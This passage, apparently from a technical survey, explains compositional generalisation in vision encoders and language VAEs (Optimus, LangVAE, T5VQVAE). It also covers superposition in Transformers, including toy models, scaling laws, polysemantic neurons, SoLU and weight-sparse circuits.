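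Their experiments used realistic computer-generated pictures of animals. Encoders trained from scratch identified almost everything correctly in familiar combinations. Accuracy was 96% or higher for new pairs of animals, which never overlapped in the picture, but fell to between 53% and 65% for new pairings of animal and texture, and to below 8% for animal and background. As in Montero and colleagues' experiments, the encoders handled new combinations well when the factors controlled different pixels.

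Brady and colleagues then used the decoder to correct the encoder. In *search*, an algorithm adjusts the encoder's latent vector until the decoder reproduces the picture. In *replay*, the decoder draws new combinations of familiar slots, and the encoder trains on these pictures. Replay greatly improved accuracy on new backgrounds, and search improved it further. Only search was possible for textures, because no slot represented texture alone. Encoders with large-scale pre-training also handled new combinations well without search or replay, so more data can make up for a missing constraint, although this approach is less data-efficient.

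Other guarantees put conditions on the training set. In *Learning by Analogy* (2025), a model can handle a new combination if, for each latent variable, some training combination has the same values for the factors that directly influence that variable. Different training pictures can cover different variables. The additive and polynomial guarantees also require a smooth decoder. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* points out that they therefore do not directly apply to models that predict discrete tokens.

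In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what must be true of a model that already generalises to new combinations of concepts. They require linear classifiers that predict concepts from an image's vector to be correct on every combination after training on only some of them, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted subset they were trained on. For concepts with two values each, they prove that the vector must then be a sum of one part per concept, and that changing different concepts must move the vector in perpendicular directions.

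This requires separate directions, but not separate coordinates. A code that stores size plus brightness and size minus brightness meets the condition, although its DCI is 0. Disentanglement scores that depend on the axes may therefore miss the separation that matters for recognising new combinations. Uselis and colleagues found this structure only partly present in the vision model families CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and models with more of it were more accurate on unseen combinations. Real classifiers will meet the requirement of identical probabilities only approximately.

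## Can a language VAE's latent space be organised by grammar, meaning or rules?

Linguists label the grammar of sentences and the role each phrase plays in an event. Researchers have used these labels to organise the latent space of a language VAE, because sentences, unlike computer-drawn pictures, come with no list of factors. The researchers first had to fit a whole sentence into one vector and get a decoder to use that vector.

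### From a sentence to a vector and back

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) built a sentence VAE from recurrent networks, which read and write one word at a time. Random samples from its prior decoded to varied, well-formed sentences, but the model did not improve performance on ordinary language modelling.

*Optimus* (2020) replaced the recurrent networks with two pretrained Transformers. The encoder was BERT, which processes all the words of a sentence at once, and the decoder was GPT-2, which predicts one token after another. The training data were about 1.99 million Wikipedia sentences of at most 64 tokens.

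*LangVAE and LangSpace* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents LangVAE, a current tool for building such models that is designed to work with many different encoders and decoders. For a sentence such as "animals require food to survive", the encoder computes one vector per token. A pooling step then reduces these to a single vector, for example by averaging them. The rest of the model works like any other VAE, with 128 latent coordinates in the paper's experiments.

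The decoder then needs a way to read z, and most designs use attention for this. At each token, an attention layer computes a query, and it also has a key and a value for every token so far. It compares the query with the keys and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is their length. Optimus adds an extra entry made from z to the keys and values, as if the sentence had one more token at the start. It also adds a projection of z to each token's embedding. *Optimus* tested both routes and found that the extra entry carried information to the decoder much more efficiently than the projection did.

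LangVAE uses a variant of the extra entry. Language models normally store the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. LangVAE multiplies z by a learned matrix to produce additional stored entries for every layer, so the pretrained encoder and decoder stay unchanged. For decoders with 3 to 7 billion parameters, this cut the number of trained parameters by about 95% on average. Training took at most about four and a half hours on two GPUs. However, training converges more slowly, and the added matrix grows with the maximum sentence length.

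### Why a strong decoder may ignore the vector

A pretrained decoder can predict much of a sentence without z. After "animals require food to", it already gives "survive" a high probability.

If the decoder models the distribution of sentences perfectly, using z cannot lower the VAE loss when β = 1. On average, each bit that z carries about the sentence reduces prediction error by at most one bit and adds at least one bit to the KL term. The posterior therefore collapses, although the decoder still produces fluent sentences.

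Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, study this problem in models that can solve the same task in several ways. Given a problem x, a router outputs a distribution r(z|x) over latent vectors, and the generator writes a solution y using x and z. During training, an encoder q also sees the solution. The standard loss can be written in two ways:

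E[−log g(y|x,z)] + KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ r(z|x)) = −log p(y|x) + KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x,y))

Here g is the generator's distribution, and p is the distribution that the router and generator produce together. Suppose the generator ignores z and behaves exactly like the pretrained model. The solution then gives no information about z, so p(z|x,y) equals r(z|x). The last term is therefore zero if the encoder also outputs r(z|x). The first term on the right is already as low as possible on solutions sampled from the pretrained model. Training therefore starts close to an optimum in which the generator ignores z.

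Their remedy gives more weight to tokens to which the original model assigns low probability, because these are often where strategies diverge. If a four-token solution has surprisals (negative log probabilities) of 0.1, 2.0, 0.1 and 0.1, weighting each token by its surprisal gives the second token 87% of the total weight instead of 25%. The loss also divides the reconstruction error by the original model's error, so that the KL term does not overwhelm the reconstruction term.

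Altabaa and Lafferty tested this with Qwen2.5 models on six kinds of synthetic task, such as sorting and solving linear equations. The standard loss preserved solution quality but left z unused or unrelated to the strategies. With the new loss, reusing the same z on a related problem usually produced the same strategy. However, the same region of the latent space could represent different strategies in different kinds of task, so a person needs to know the task to interpret z.

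Earlier language VAEs relied on simpler remedies. One is to raise the KL weight from 0 to 1 repeatedly during training. Another is to stop penalising the KL term below a threshold. A third, word dropout, hides some of the previous words from the decoder.

Keeping the KL weight very low also prevents collapse, but in *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018), a constant weight of 0.001 made the VAE behave much like a plain autoencoder. Models with better reconstructions typically had less continuous latent spaces, and their random latent vectors decoded to worse sentences. The study measured reconstruction with BLEU, which compares the words and short phrases of two texts and equals 1 when they are identical.

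### Moving between sentences

To interpolate between two sentences, a researcher encodes both and decodes points on the straight line between their vectors:

z_t = (1 − t) z₁ + t z₂

Carvalho and colleagues did this for "humans require freshwater for survival" and "animals require food to survive". The first steps decoded to "humans require water for survival", "nonhumans require water for survival" and "animals require water and food". Four later steps in a row gave "animals require food for survival".

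The latent vector moved by the same amount each time, but the text stayed the same for several steps and then changed by a word or more. A language decoder's probabilities vary continuously with z, but it must output whole tokens, so the text cannot change gradually. A latent space for text is therefore smooth if successive changes are small and sensible.

Vector arithmetic is less predictable. Adding the vectors for "animals require food for survival" and "animals require warmth for survival" gave sentences such as "animals produce milk" and "animals usually eat plants". All the results were about animals, but none kept "require", which is in both original sentences.

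One possible reason is that the sum lies too far from the centre. If each coordinate has variance 1 over the training data, the sum of two unrelated encodings has variance 2, and the sum of two nearly identical ones has variance close to 4. The decoder had little training that far out. Halving the sum brings it back into range, but the result is the midpoint of the interpolation between the two encodings.

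### Separate encoders for syntax and meaning

When sentences share a grammatical pattern, a language VAE can preserve the pattern but lose the words that distinguish them. Given "a bee is a kind of living thing", Optimus returned "a frog is a kind of amphibian", which keeps the pattern "x is a kind of y" but not the content.

Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Graph-Induced Syntactic-Semantic Spaces in Transformer-Based Variational AutoEncoders*, split the latent vector into two halves. A graph neural network, which passes information along the branches of the sentence's parse tree, produces the syntax half, and BERT produces the meaning half. In the basic version of their design, syntax enters the decoder's attention through the queries, and meaning enters through the keys and values.

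On short science explanations, the best version reached a BLEU of 0.65, against 0.35 for the paper's Optimus baseline. The same pair of encoders scored 0.17 when the decoder received both halves as an extra attention entry, as in Optimus, so separate encoders alone did not produce the gain. Two BERT encoders with no graph network scored 0.49 with this same setup, so some of the benefit may come from having a second encoder.

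The choice of baseline may also make the gain look larger than it is. A later paper from the same group reports 0.68 for a pretrained Optimus with the same latent size. Both papers give identical scores for four other baselines, which suggests that they used the same test sentences. The separate encoders did not improve reconstruction over this stronger Optimus.

They did improve control. When Zhang and colleagues moved the meaning half at random and held the syntax half fixed, the parse trees of the decoded sentences changed less than those from Optimus.

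The two halves did not help with unfamiliar symbols. The same models also learned to reconstruct mathematical expressions such as U + cos(n). The best version correctly reconstructed every expression that was like those in training. When the expressions used a different set of variables, neither it nor Optimus reproduced any exactly. On expressions longer than those in training, the best version got 10% right and Optimus got 14%.

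### Regions for semantic roles

Semantic role labels show who does what in a sentence, which grammar alone does not. In "animals require food", "animals" is the first argument (ARG0), "require" is the predicate (PRED) and "food" is the second argument (ARG1). A role combined with its content is a property that many sentences share, such as "ARG0 is animals".

The survey of language autoencoders by Zhang and colleagues describes an approach that gives each of these properties its own region of the latent space, for example a convex cone. A sentence then lies where the regions for its subject, predicate and object overlap. To encourage such regions, one model replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on the roles r:

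p(x, r, z) = p(x|z, r) · p(z|r) · p(r)

Yingji Zhang's thesis, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, also adds an invertible network to an autoencoder with frozen weights. Trained with role labels, the network rearranges the sentence vectors into better-separated clusters, and it loses no information because it is invertible.

Convex cones would make vector arithmetic reliable. A convex cone contains the sum of any two of its members, so adding two sentences about animals should give another sentence about animals. The LangVAE example fits this for the subject but not for the predicate, since the sum of two "require" sentences left the region for "require".

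Carvalho and colleagues used the labels more simply, as extra inputs to the encoder. They trained twelve encoder-decoder pairings on 12,496 short science sentences, each with and without role labels. The labels raised reconstruction BLEU in every pairing except the three with Mistral as the decoder. With BERT and GPT-2, for example, it rose from 0.76 to 0.84. Some of the 200 test sentences were also in the training set, so these scores may overstate how well the models handle new sentences.

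Role labels had an inconsistent effect on disentanglement. A score based on the classifier test of Higgins and colleagues rose in seven pairings and fell in five. With BERT and the decoder Llama, it fell from 0.62 to 0.59, even though sentences about water and animals looked better separated on a two-dimensional map of the latent space. Role labels therefore improved information retention more reliably than they improved disentanglement.

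### Vectors for reasoning rules

A third kind of structure is the rule that leads from premises to a conclusion. *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs* (Zhang, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) uses a 32-dimensional latent vector to represent rules such as differentiation, or the syllogism that infers "all A are C" from "all A are B" and "all B are C".

For each problem, a word-overlap search finds 12 solved examples of the same rule. A BERT encoder turns each example into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the rule as it applies to similar problems. A second BERT encoder receives only the rule's name and the new premise, and supplies a prior that depends on the problem. A classifier must be able to identify the rule from this second encoder's output. Zhang and colleagues fully retrained the decoder, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a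 billion parameters.

They compared three ways of passing z to the decoder: as an extra attention entry, added to the keys and values, or added to the queries. Adding it to the queries generally worked best. The table shows results for that version with two different weights on the classifier's loss. The last column gives BLEU, and the others give accuracy.

| Model | Mathematics | Mathematics, new variables | Syllogisms | Science explanations |
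|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B alone | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| VAE, no trainable prior | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| VAE, classifier weight 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| VAE, classifier weight 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

The latent vector helped with familiar mathematics and syllogisms, but not with science explanations. Every version failed almost completely on mathematics with new variables. A model that had learned the rule for differentiation independently of its examples should have handled different variable names.

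More supervision did not always improve performance. The rules formed clear clusters when the classifier weight was 1.0, and these disappeared when it was close to zero. Yet accuracy was higher with a weight of 0.5 than with 1.0, and the best syllogism score came from a version without the trainable prior that a classifier would need as input. Separating the rules and improving accuracy are therefore different goals in this model, although the study doesn't show that one harms the other.

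Some of the gain came from the choice of examples. Picking examples at random lowered mathematics accuracy from 0.39 to 0.30 in the version without a trainable prior, and from 0.53 to 0.06 when z entered through the keys and values instead. The language model without a latent vector could not benefit from examples in its prompt, because it kept writing further examples after its answer, and Zhang and colleagues counted this extra text against it.

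The encoders receive the name of the rule as part of their input, so clear clusters show that the vector keeps this label, but not that the encoder worked out the rule from the examples. Zhang and colleagues state that they did not set out to study generalisation or the composition of rules. A test of composition could have the model apply two familiar rules in an order that never occurred in training. A test of control could replace the vector for differentiation with the one for integration and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

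All these experiments use a narrow range of language. The science sentences are short and repeat patterns such as "x is a kind of y". Most of the decoders are also small by current standards. LangVAE has worked with decoders of up to 14 billion parameters, but only on short texts. None of these experiments tests how much of a paragraph's structure one vector could hold.

### Rounding to a codebook

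All these models use continuous latent vectors, but the VQ-VAE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced for images in 2017, replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in its codebook.

Suppose the codebook contains four vectors:

e₁ = (0, 0), e₂ = (1, 0.2), e₃ = (0.2, 1), e₄ = (1.1, 1.1)

If the encoder outputs (0.8, 0.5), the squared distances to the four entries are 0.89, 0.13, 0.61 and 0.45. The nearest is e₂, so the decoder receives (1, 0.2). An output of (0.8, 0.6) also rounds to e₂, so the decoder's input does not change. At (0.8, 0.7), the nearest entry is e₄, and the input jumps to (1.1, 1.1). Such rounding could help explain why interventions on the latent vectors of Roy and colleagues' VQ-VAE had almost no effect.

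Rounding also blocks training, because a small change in the encoder's output usually has no effect on the decoder. VQ-VAEs typically pass the decoder's training signal back to the encoder as if the rounding step were absent. Two further terms keep the encoder's output E(x) and its nearest entry e_k close together:

‖sg[E(x)] − e_k‖² + 0.25 ‖E(x) − sg[e_k]‖²

The symbol sg marks a value that training treats as fixed. The first term moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the second moves the output towards the entry. In the example, the squared distance of 0.13 contributes 0.13 to the first term and about 0.03 to the second.

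A VQ-VAE has no KL term that pushes it towards collapse. If the prior gives each of K codebook entries the same probability and the encoder chooses one entry, the KL divergence is ln K for every input, or about 1.39 for four entries. This constant has no effect on training, so the designer can leave it out.

### T5VQVAE

*Improving Semantic Control in Discrete Latent Spaces with Transformer Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to T5, a Transformer with an encoder and a decoder. The resulting model, T5VQVAE, rounds each token's vector separately to one of the 10,000 vectors in its codebook. The decoder attends to the resulting sequence of codes.

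On the science sentences, T5VQVAE reached a reconstruction BLEU of 0.82, against 0.68 for the best Optimus model. Zhang and colleagues also measured interpolation smoothness, which is the distance in meaning between the first and last sentences divided by the total distance along the path between them. The average was 0.65 for T5VQVAE and 0.22 for Optimus. A score of 0.22 corresponds to a path about four and a half times as long as the direct one.

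Its codes also allow edits to single words. In "an animal requires warmth in cold environments", changing the code at the position of "requires" gave "needs", "brings" and "wants". Given "a shark is a kind of fish" and "a fish is a kind of aquatic animal", Zhang and colleagues replaced the codes for "fish" in the first sentence with those for "aquatic animal". The decoder then produced the correct conclusion, that a shark is a kind of aquatic animal. Edits were less successful when the model had to draw the conclusion itself. Changing one code in the premises changed the conclusion from "a child is a kind of object" to "a young object is a kind of child".

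These comparisons do not isolate the effect of rounding. T5VQVAE stores one code for each token, whereas Optimus stores one vector for the whole sentence, so T5VQVAE preserves word order almost automatically. The two models also use different pretrained networks and interpolation methods. T5VQVAE moves each position separately from one code to another, while Optimus follows a straight line.

The bottleneck still lowers performance. When writing a conclusion from two premises, T5VQVAE scored 0.46 and an ordinary T5 of the same size scored 0.57. On mathematical derivations, the scores were 0.76 and 0.97. With unfamiliar variables, T5VQVAE's reconstruction BLEU was 0.62, barely above Optimus's 0.61.

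### Continuous, discrete and sparse codes

The survey compares VAEs and VQ-VAEs with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which represent a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The table combines the survey's comparison with points that follow from the form of each code.

| | Continuous (VAE) | Discrete (VQ-VAE) | Sparse (SAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Every point on the path is a usable input to the decoder | The path jumps from code to code | The average of two codes contains the features of both, at reduced strength |
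| Optimisation | Small steps along a gradient | Search over combinations of codes | Gradual changes in feature strength, but a discrete choice of which features to use |
| Composition | Adding or averaging vectors | Swapping codes | Adding or removing features |
| Readability | Directions or regions, usually found with labels | A finite list of codes to inspect | A few active features to interpret for each input |

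Continuous and discrete latent spaces differ most clearly in how they can be optimised. To find a continuous latent vector z that explains several solved examples, a person can start with a guess and repeatedly move z in the direction that makes the known answers more probable. A codebook has no such direction, and ten tokens chosen from 10,000 codes allow 10⁴⁰ combinations, so a search has to build sequences step by step and keep only the most promising ones.

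Zhang and colleagues conclude in the survey that discrete codes restrict composition. The shark example is a partial exception, since swapping codes combined two sentences correctly where adding vectors often fails. But swapping works only if the two parts occupy separate positions. Sentiment or tense can affect many words at once, in which case no single code is the right one to swap. Zhang and colleagues' main reservations about SAEs are that sums of directions may be too simple for complex meanings, and that features learned without labels may not match the task.

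### Are discrete codes easier to read?

According to the survey, discrete codes are also easier to interpret than continuous ones. A finite codebook is easier to inspect than a continuous space because a person can list every sentence for which the model used a given code, but the code is interpretable only if those sentences have something recognisable in common.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements for T5VQVAE give mixed support. They counted how many different codes the model used for the same word in the same role. "Not" had two codes and "animal" had three, but "are" had six and "is" had 24. Zhang and colleagues suggest that common predicates spread out because they occur in so many sentences. The counts don't show whether the 24 codes represent different uses of "is", such as membership in a category and possession of a property, or arbitrary divisions of one use.

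"Animal" has the same number of codes and the same distances between them whether it is the first or the second argument of a verb. This suggests that the model uses the same three codes in both roles. If so, the codes identify the word but not its role, and a person would have to infer from the other codes whether the animal is eating or being eaten.

The counts also cover only the number of codes per word. A word with a single code is easy to find, but if that code also stands for twenty other words, seeing it reveals little about which word is meant. Measuring readability would therefore also require the number of words per code.

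The successful edits are good evidence of localised control, but they may result from storing one latent vector per token. A continuous model with the same layout might allow the same edits. A fair comparison would be to train two versions of T5VQVAE that differ only in whether they round these vectors, then ask people to predict the effect of changing a single vector.

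## Why do Transformers store many features in few dimensions?

A language model has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens, and an unknown number of more abstract properties, using vectors of a few thousand numbers. If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, most would not fit. Superposition lets the model fit more features by having them share dimensions, which works as long as few are active at once. Because the features' directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up traces of others.

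The standard account comes from a toy model that researchers at Anthropic published in 2022. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, an input has d features with values f₁ to f_d, and a layer with m < d dimensions stores them as a weighted sum of directions:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other (their dot product is not zero) and a single decoder can recover every feature's value from h to within a stated tolerance. The usual score for recovery is R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the feature's average value.

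### Two features in one number

In the smallest case, two features share one number. Let the first be "the text is in French" and the second "the text mentions a dog". Each has the value 1 for 5% of texts and 0 for the rest, independently of the other. The layer stores

h = f₁ − f₂

and the decoder computes ReLU(h) for French and ReLU(−h) for the dog, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The table lists the four possible cases, with the best linear estimate of f₁ for comparison.

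| French | Dog | Share of texts | h | ReLU decoder (French, dog) | Best linear estimate for French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90.25% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.75% | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.75% | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only for French texts that mention a dog, which are 0.25% of the total. Any decoder that got these right would get the first row wrong, because h is 0 in both cases. For features that are active with probability p, the decoder's R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 here and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

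The best linear decoder has an R² of exactly ½, however rare the features are, because half of the variation in h comes from the dog feature and a linear decoder can't remove it. Whenever a dog appears in an English text, the estimate for French drops to −0.45. ReLU sets such negative values to zero.

Sharing is worthwhile because the alternative is to drop a feature. If the layer stored French exactly and always decoded the dog as 0, the average squared error would be 0.05. With sharing, it is 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005, one tenth as large. In this comparison, sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below ½.

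The same arrangement makes the layer harder to read and edit. A researcher who trains a linear probe for French would get a score of ½ and might conclude that the layer only half represents the language, although a decoder with one simple nonlinearity recovers it almost perfectly. Localised edits work in most cases but fail when both features should be active. For example, adding a dog to a French text means subtracting 1 from h, which gives 0, and the decoder then detects neither French nor a dog.

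### More features and more dimensions

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the linear readouts for the other two are −½, and ReLU sets them to zero. When two are active at strength 1, the readout for each is ½. When all three are equally active, their contributions cancel and h is zero.

When five features are arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions, an active feature adds 0.31 to the readouts of its two neighbours. ReLU alone does not remove this interference because it is positive. Subtracting 0.31 from every readout would remove it, but the active feature would then read as 0.69 instead of 1.

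The 2022 toy model was free to choose its own arrangement. Its training minimised

‖f − ReLU(WᵀWf + b)‖²

where the columns of W are the feature directions and b holds the amounts added to each readout. Depending on how rare and how important the features were, the trained models gave some of them a dimension each, made others share, and dropped the rest. The shared features often formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons. Shi and colleagues describe a measure of how much room each feature gets in such shapes: ½ of a dimension in a pair, ⅔ in a triangle and ⅖ in a pentagon. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions.

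The effect of sharing dimensions also depends on which features share them. Two features that rarely occur together, such as "the text is in French" and "the text is in German", can point in opposite directions with little harm. Features that often occur together may need separate directions, or they may help to reconstruct each other if they point the same way.

A real layer can store far more features than these small examples because a space with many dimensions contains a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. If 50,000 features share 1,000 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.031, but a good arrangement can keep every overlap close to that. The number of features active at once is a tighter limit. If 32 other features are active at full strength and each overlaps by 0.031, the interference could in the worst case be as large as the signal. If the overlaps had random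 signs, the interference would typically be about 0.18 times the signal.

The width a layer needs therefore depends on how its features are decoded. According to results collected by Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that must work for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as k². A width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough for a decoder that solves a separate optimisation problem for each input. These results apply to encoders designed to be readable, and a trained network may not meet the same conditions.

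Layers also have to compute new features, such as "French text that mentions a dog", and this takes more width than storing them. For a fixed number of active features, the width needed to store d′ yes-or-no features grows only with the logarithm of d′. But if a network of fixed depth and numerical precision must be able to compute any ordering of d′ such combinations, depending on how its weights are set, its width must grow at least as fast as √d′. A layer can therefore store far more features than the network can use in its computations.

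Training does not always produce networks in which features share neurons for computation either. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, a network with 50 neurons had to compute a simple function of each of 100 features. When trained with squared error as the loss, it computed the function for half of the features and ignored the rest. When trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it spread each feature over five to seven neurons and computed the function for all 100, though with somewhat weakened outputs.

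### Does superposition explain why wider models do better?

If interference between features limits a language model, widening the model should help by a predictable amount. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a version of the toy model to work out this prediction and compares it with real language models.

Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks weights towards zero, controlled the amount of superposition in the model. Ordinary weight decay made the model drop rare features, while a reversed version that pushed each feature's vector towards length 1 made it represent every feature.

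When superposition was weak, the loss came from the dropped features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the total frequency of the features after the first m falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width therefore lowers the loss by only 13%. When the feature frequencies did not follow a power law, neither did the loss.

Under strong superposition, the loss was roughly inversely proportional to the model's width, m, for a wide range of frequency distributions. This is because when many directions share m dimensions and spread out as evenly as they can, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, and the squared error from interference is proportional to that average. The loss fell faster with width only when the frequencies were very uneven (α above about 1.5). At equal width, models with stronger superposition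 had lower losses.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its row in the output matrix as its direction. The average squared overlap between these rows fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses with

loss = C/m^a + a remainder that does not depend on model size

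and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. With this exponent, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part that depends on size. Published results for the Chinchilla models gave a similar exponent, 0.88 ± 0.06.

The match is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that interference causes the loss. The measurements of overlap treat tokens as features and cover only the output matrix. They leave out the intermediate layers, where a model would represent more abstract properties, as Shi and colleagues point out.

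The wider models in these families are usually also deeper, and a Transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the losses from limited width and limited depth fall at similar rates, because developers keep the two in balance. That is plausible, but it means the fitted exponent combines the effects of width and depth.

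Depth matters at these budgets. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in 152 shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best depth grew roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.46, which implies that the best width grew only as the parameter count to the power 0.27. A plot of loss against width for such models would therefore also include the benefit of the added layers.

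An exponent near 1 alone can't identify the mechanism, because other mechanisms can produce it too. In one earlier theory, many parameters do the same job with independent noise, which averages out as their number grows, making the loss proportional to 1/m. Liu and colleagues argue that this applies mainly to models with more capacity than their task needs.

A direct test would change the overlap between features in a language model while holding its width, depth and training data fixed, and check whether the loss changes as predicted. Liu and colleagues did this in the toy model but not in a language model. They suggest that the good results of nGPT, a design that keeps vectors at length 1, may come from stronger superposition.

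### Overlap and adversarial inputs

Superposition saves space because interference between features is usually small and scattered on ordinary inputs. But an attacker can choose an input that makes many small overlaps add up in the same direction. In the 2022 toy model, as superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled to attacks that changed the input by at most a tenth of the average input size.

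Shi and colleagues also describe a later experiment with synthetic data, in which a narrow layer had to separate several classes. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This result supports a causal link in small models, but the test also changed the layer's width.

The evidence from larger networks is indirect and partly contradictory. Researchers have estimated how much superposition a network has before and after training it to resist attacks. One measure fell as the networks became more robust, while another sometimes rose. If the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack holds in large models, superposition would improve performance on familiar inputs but worsen it on inputs chosen by an adversary.

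### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic when several feature directions involve the same neuron. But polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways, so finding them does not establish superposition.

One reason a neuron can respond to several features is a rotation, like the one that mixed size and brightness in the VAE. If a layer with two neurons stores "French" along (0.71, 0.71) and "dog" along (−0.71, 0.71), both neurons respond to both features. But the two directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. This isn't superposition, because the layer has as many dimensions as features.

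Rotation is a more natural explanation for the residual stream than for MLP neurons, because the residual stream's coordinates have no special role in theory. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that an MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect features to line up with neurons. A ReLU, for example, would change the −0.71 in the rotated code to 0.

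Chance can also make neurons polysemantic. Weights are random at the start of training, so two unrelated features may both happen to activate the same neuron most strongly. Training then strengthens both connections. Shi and colleagues report that this happened even in models with enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and that noise or a penalty favouring sparse activations can keep both features on the same neuron. Adding neurons would reduce true superposition, but it would not necessarily separate features that share a neuron by chance.

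To demonstrate superposition, researchers must show that a layer holds more recoverable features than dimensions. This is easy in a toy model, whose features are known. In a trained Transformer, they must first find the features, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and errors in that step affect the count. Lists of the texts that most activate a neuron are weak evidence, because an earlier study of the language model BERT found coherent themes for random directions about as often as for neurons. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained language model. In 2026, researchers again questioned how polysemantic neurons are.

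### SoLU and the performance it lost

If superposition helps a model predict text, then preventing it should make the predictions worse. Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 by changing the function that MLP neurons apply. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, computes

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where softmax turns the layer's values into positive shares that sum to 1, with much larger shares for the larger values. A signal concentrated in one neuron therefore passes almost unchanged, while one spread over many neurons shrinks. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. After SoLU, the first has a length of about 3.8 and the second a length of 1. This should push the model to give important features their own neurons.

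The neurons did seem much easier to interpret, but the SoLU models predicted text only about as well as ordinary models that were 30–50% smaller. The drop in performance was greater for larger models.

Adding a normalisation step after SoLU removed the loss in performance. From 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the new models performed as well as ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. Elhage and colleagues think this difference is probably noise. Scores on most other language tasks were also similar.

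Evaluators read texts that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers. With only 60 neurons from each model, a difference of nine percentage points could easily be chance.

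The normalisation step complicates this result. It rescales the whole vector to a standard size, so it can enlarge signals that SoLU shrank because they were spread over many neurons. The evaluators looked at activations before this step, when such signals are small and easy to miss.

One of the researchers checked about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The check was informal and not blinded, but it fits the suspicion that superposition had returned through the small activations. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability because it gives little information about what a neuron does when it is weakly active.

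SoLU therefore isn't a clear case of making a model more readable without losing performance. Performance fell when the design suppressed shared directions and recovered when they could return, as the superposition account predicts. This evidence is circumstantial, though, because Elhage and colleagues originally added the normalisation to help with optimisation and activation scale, which may explain some of the recovery. A 16-layer model with normalisation but no SoLU also showed about half of the gain in interpretable neurons.

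### Transformers with mostly zero weights

While SoLU restricts a layer's activations, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the weights in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which made it harder to spread a feature over many coordinates.

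They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task after they replaced all other activations with their averages. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with equal loss on the training task.

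The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which raises the score of the matching closing mark. The second neuron stores two possibilities in one number, as h = f₁ − f₂ does, but it loses no information because no mark is both single and double.

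Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head detects a nested list when that average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

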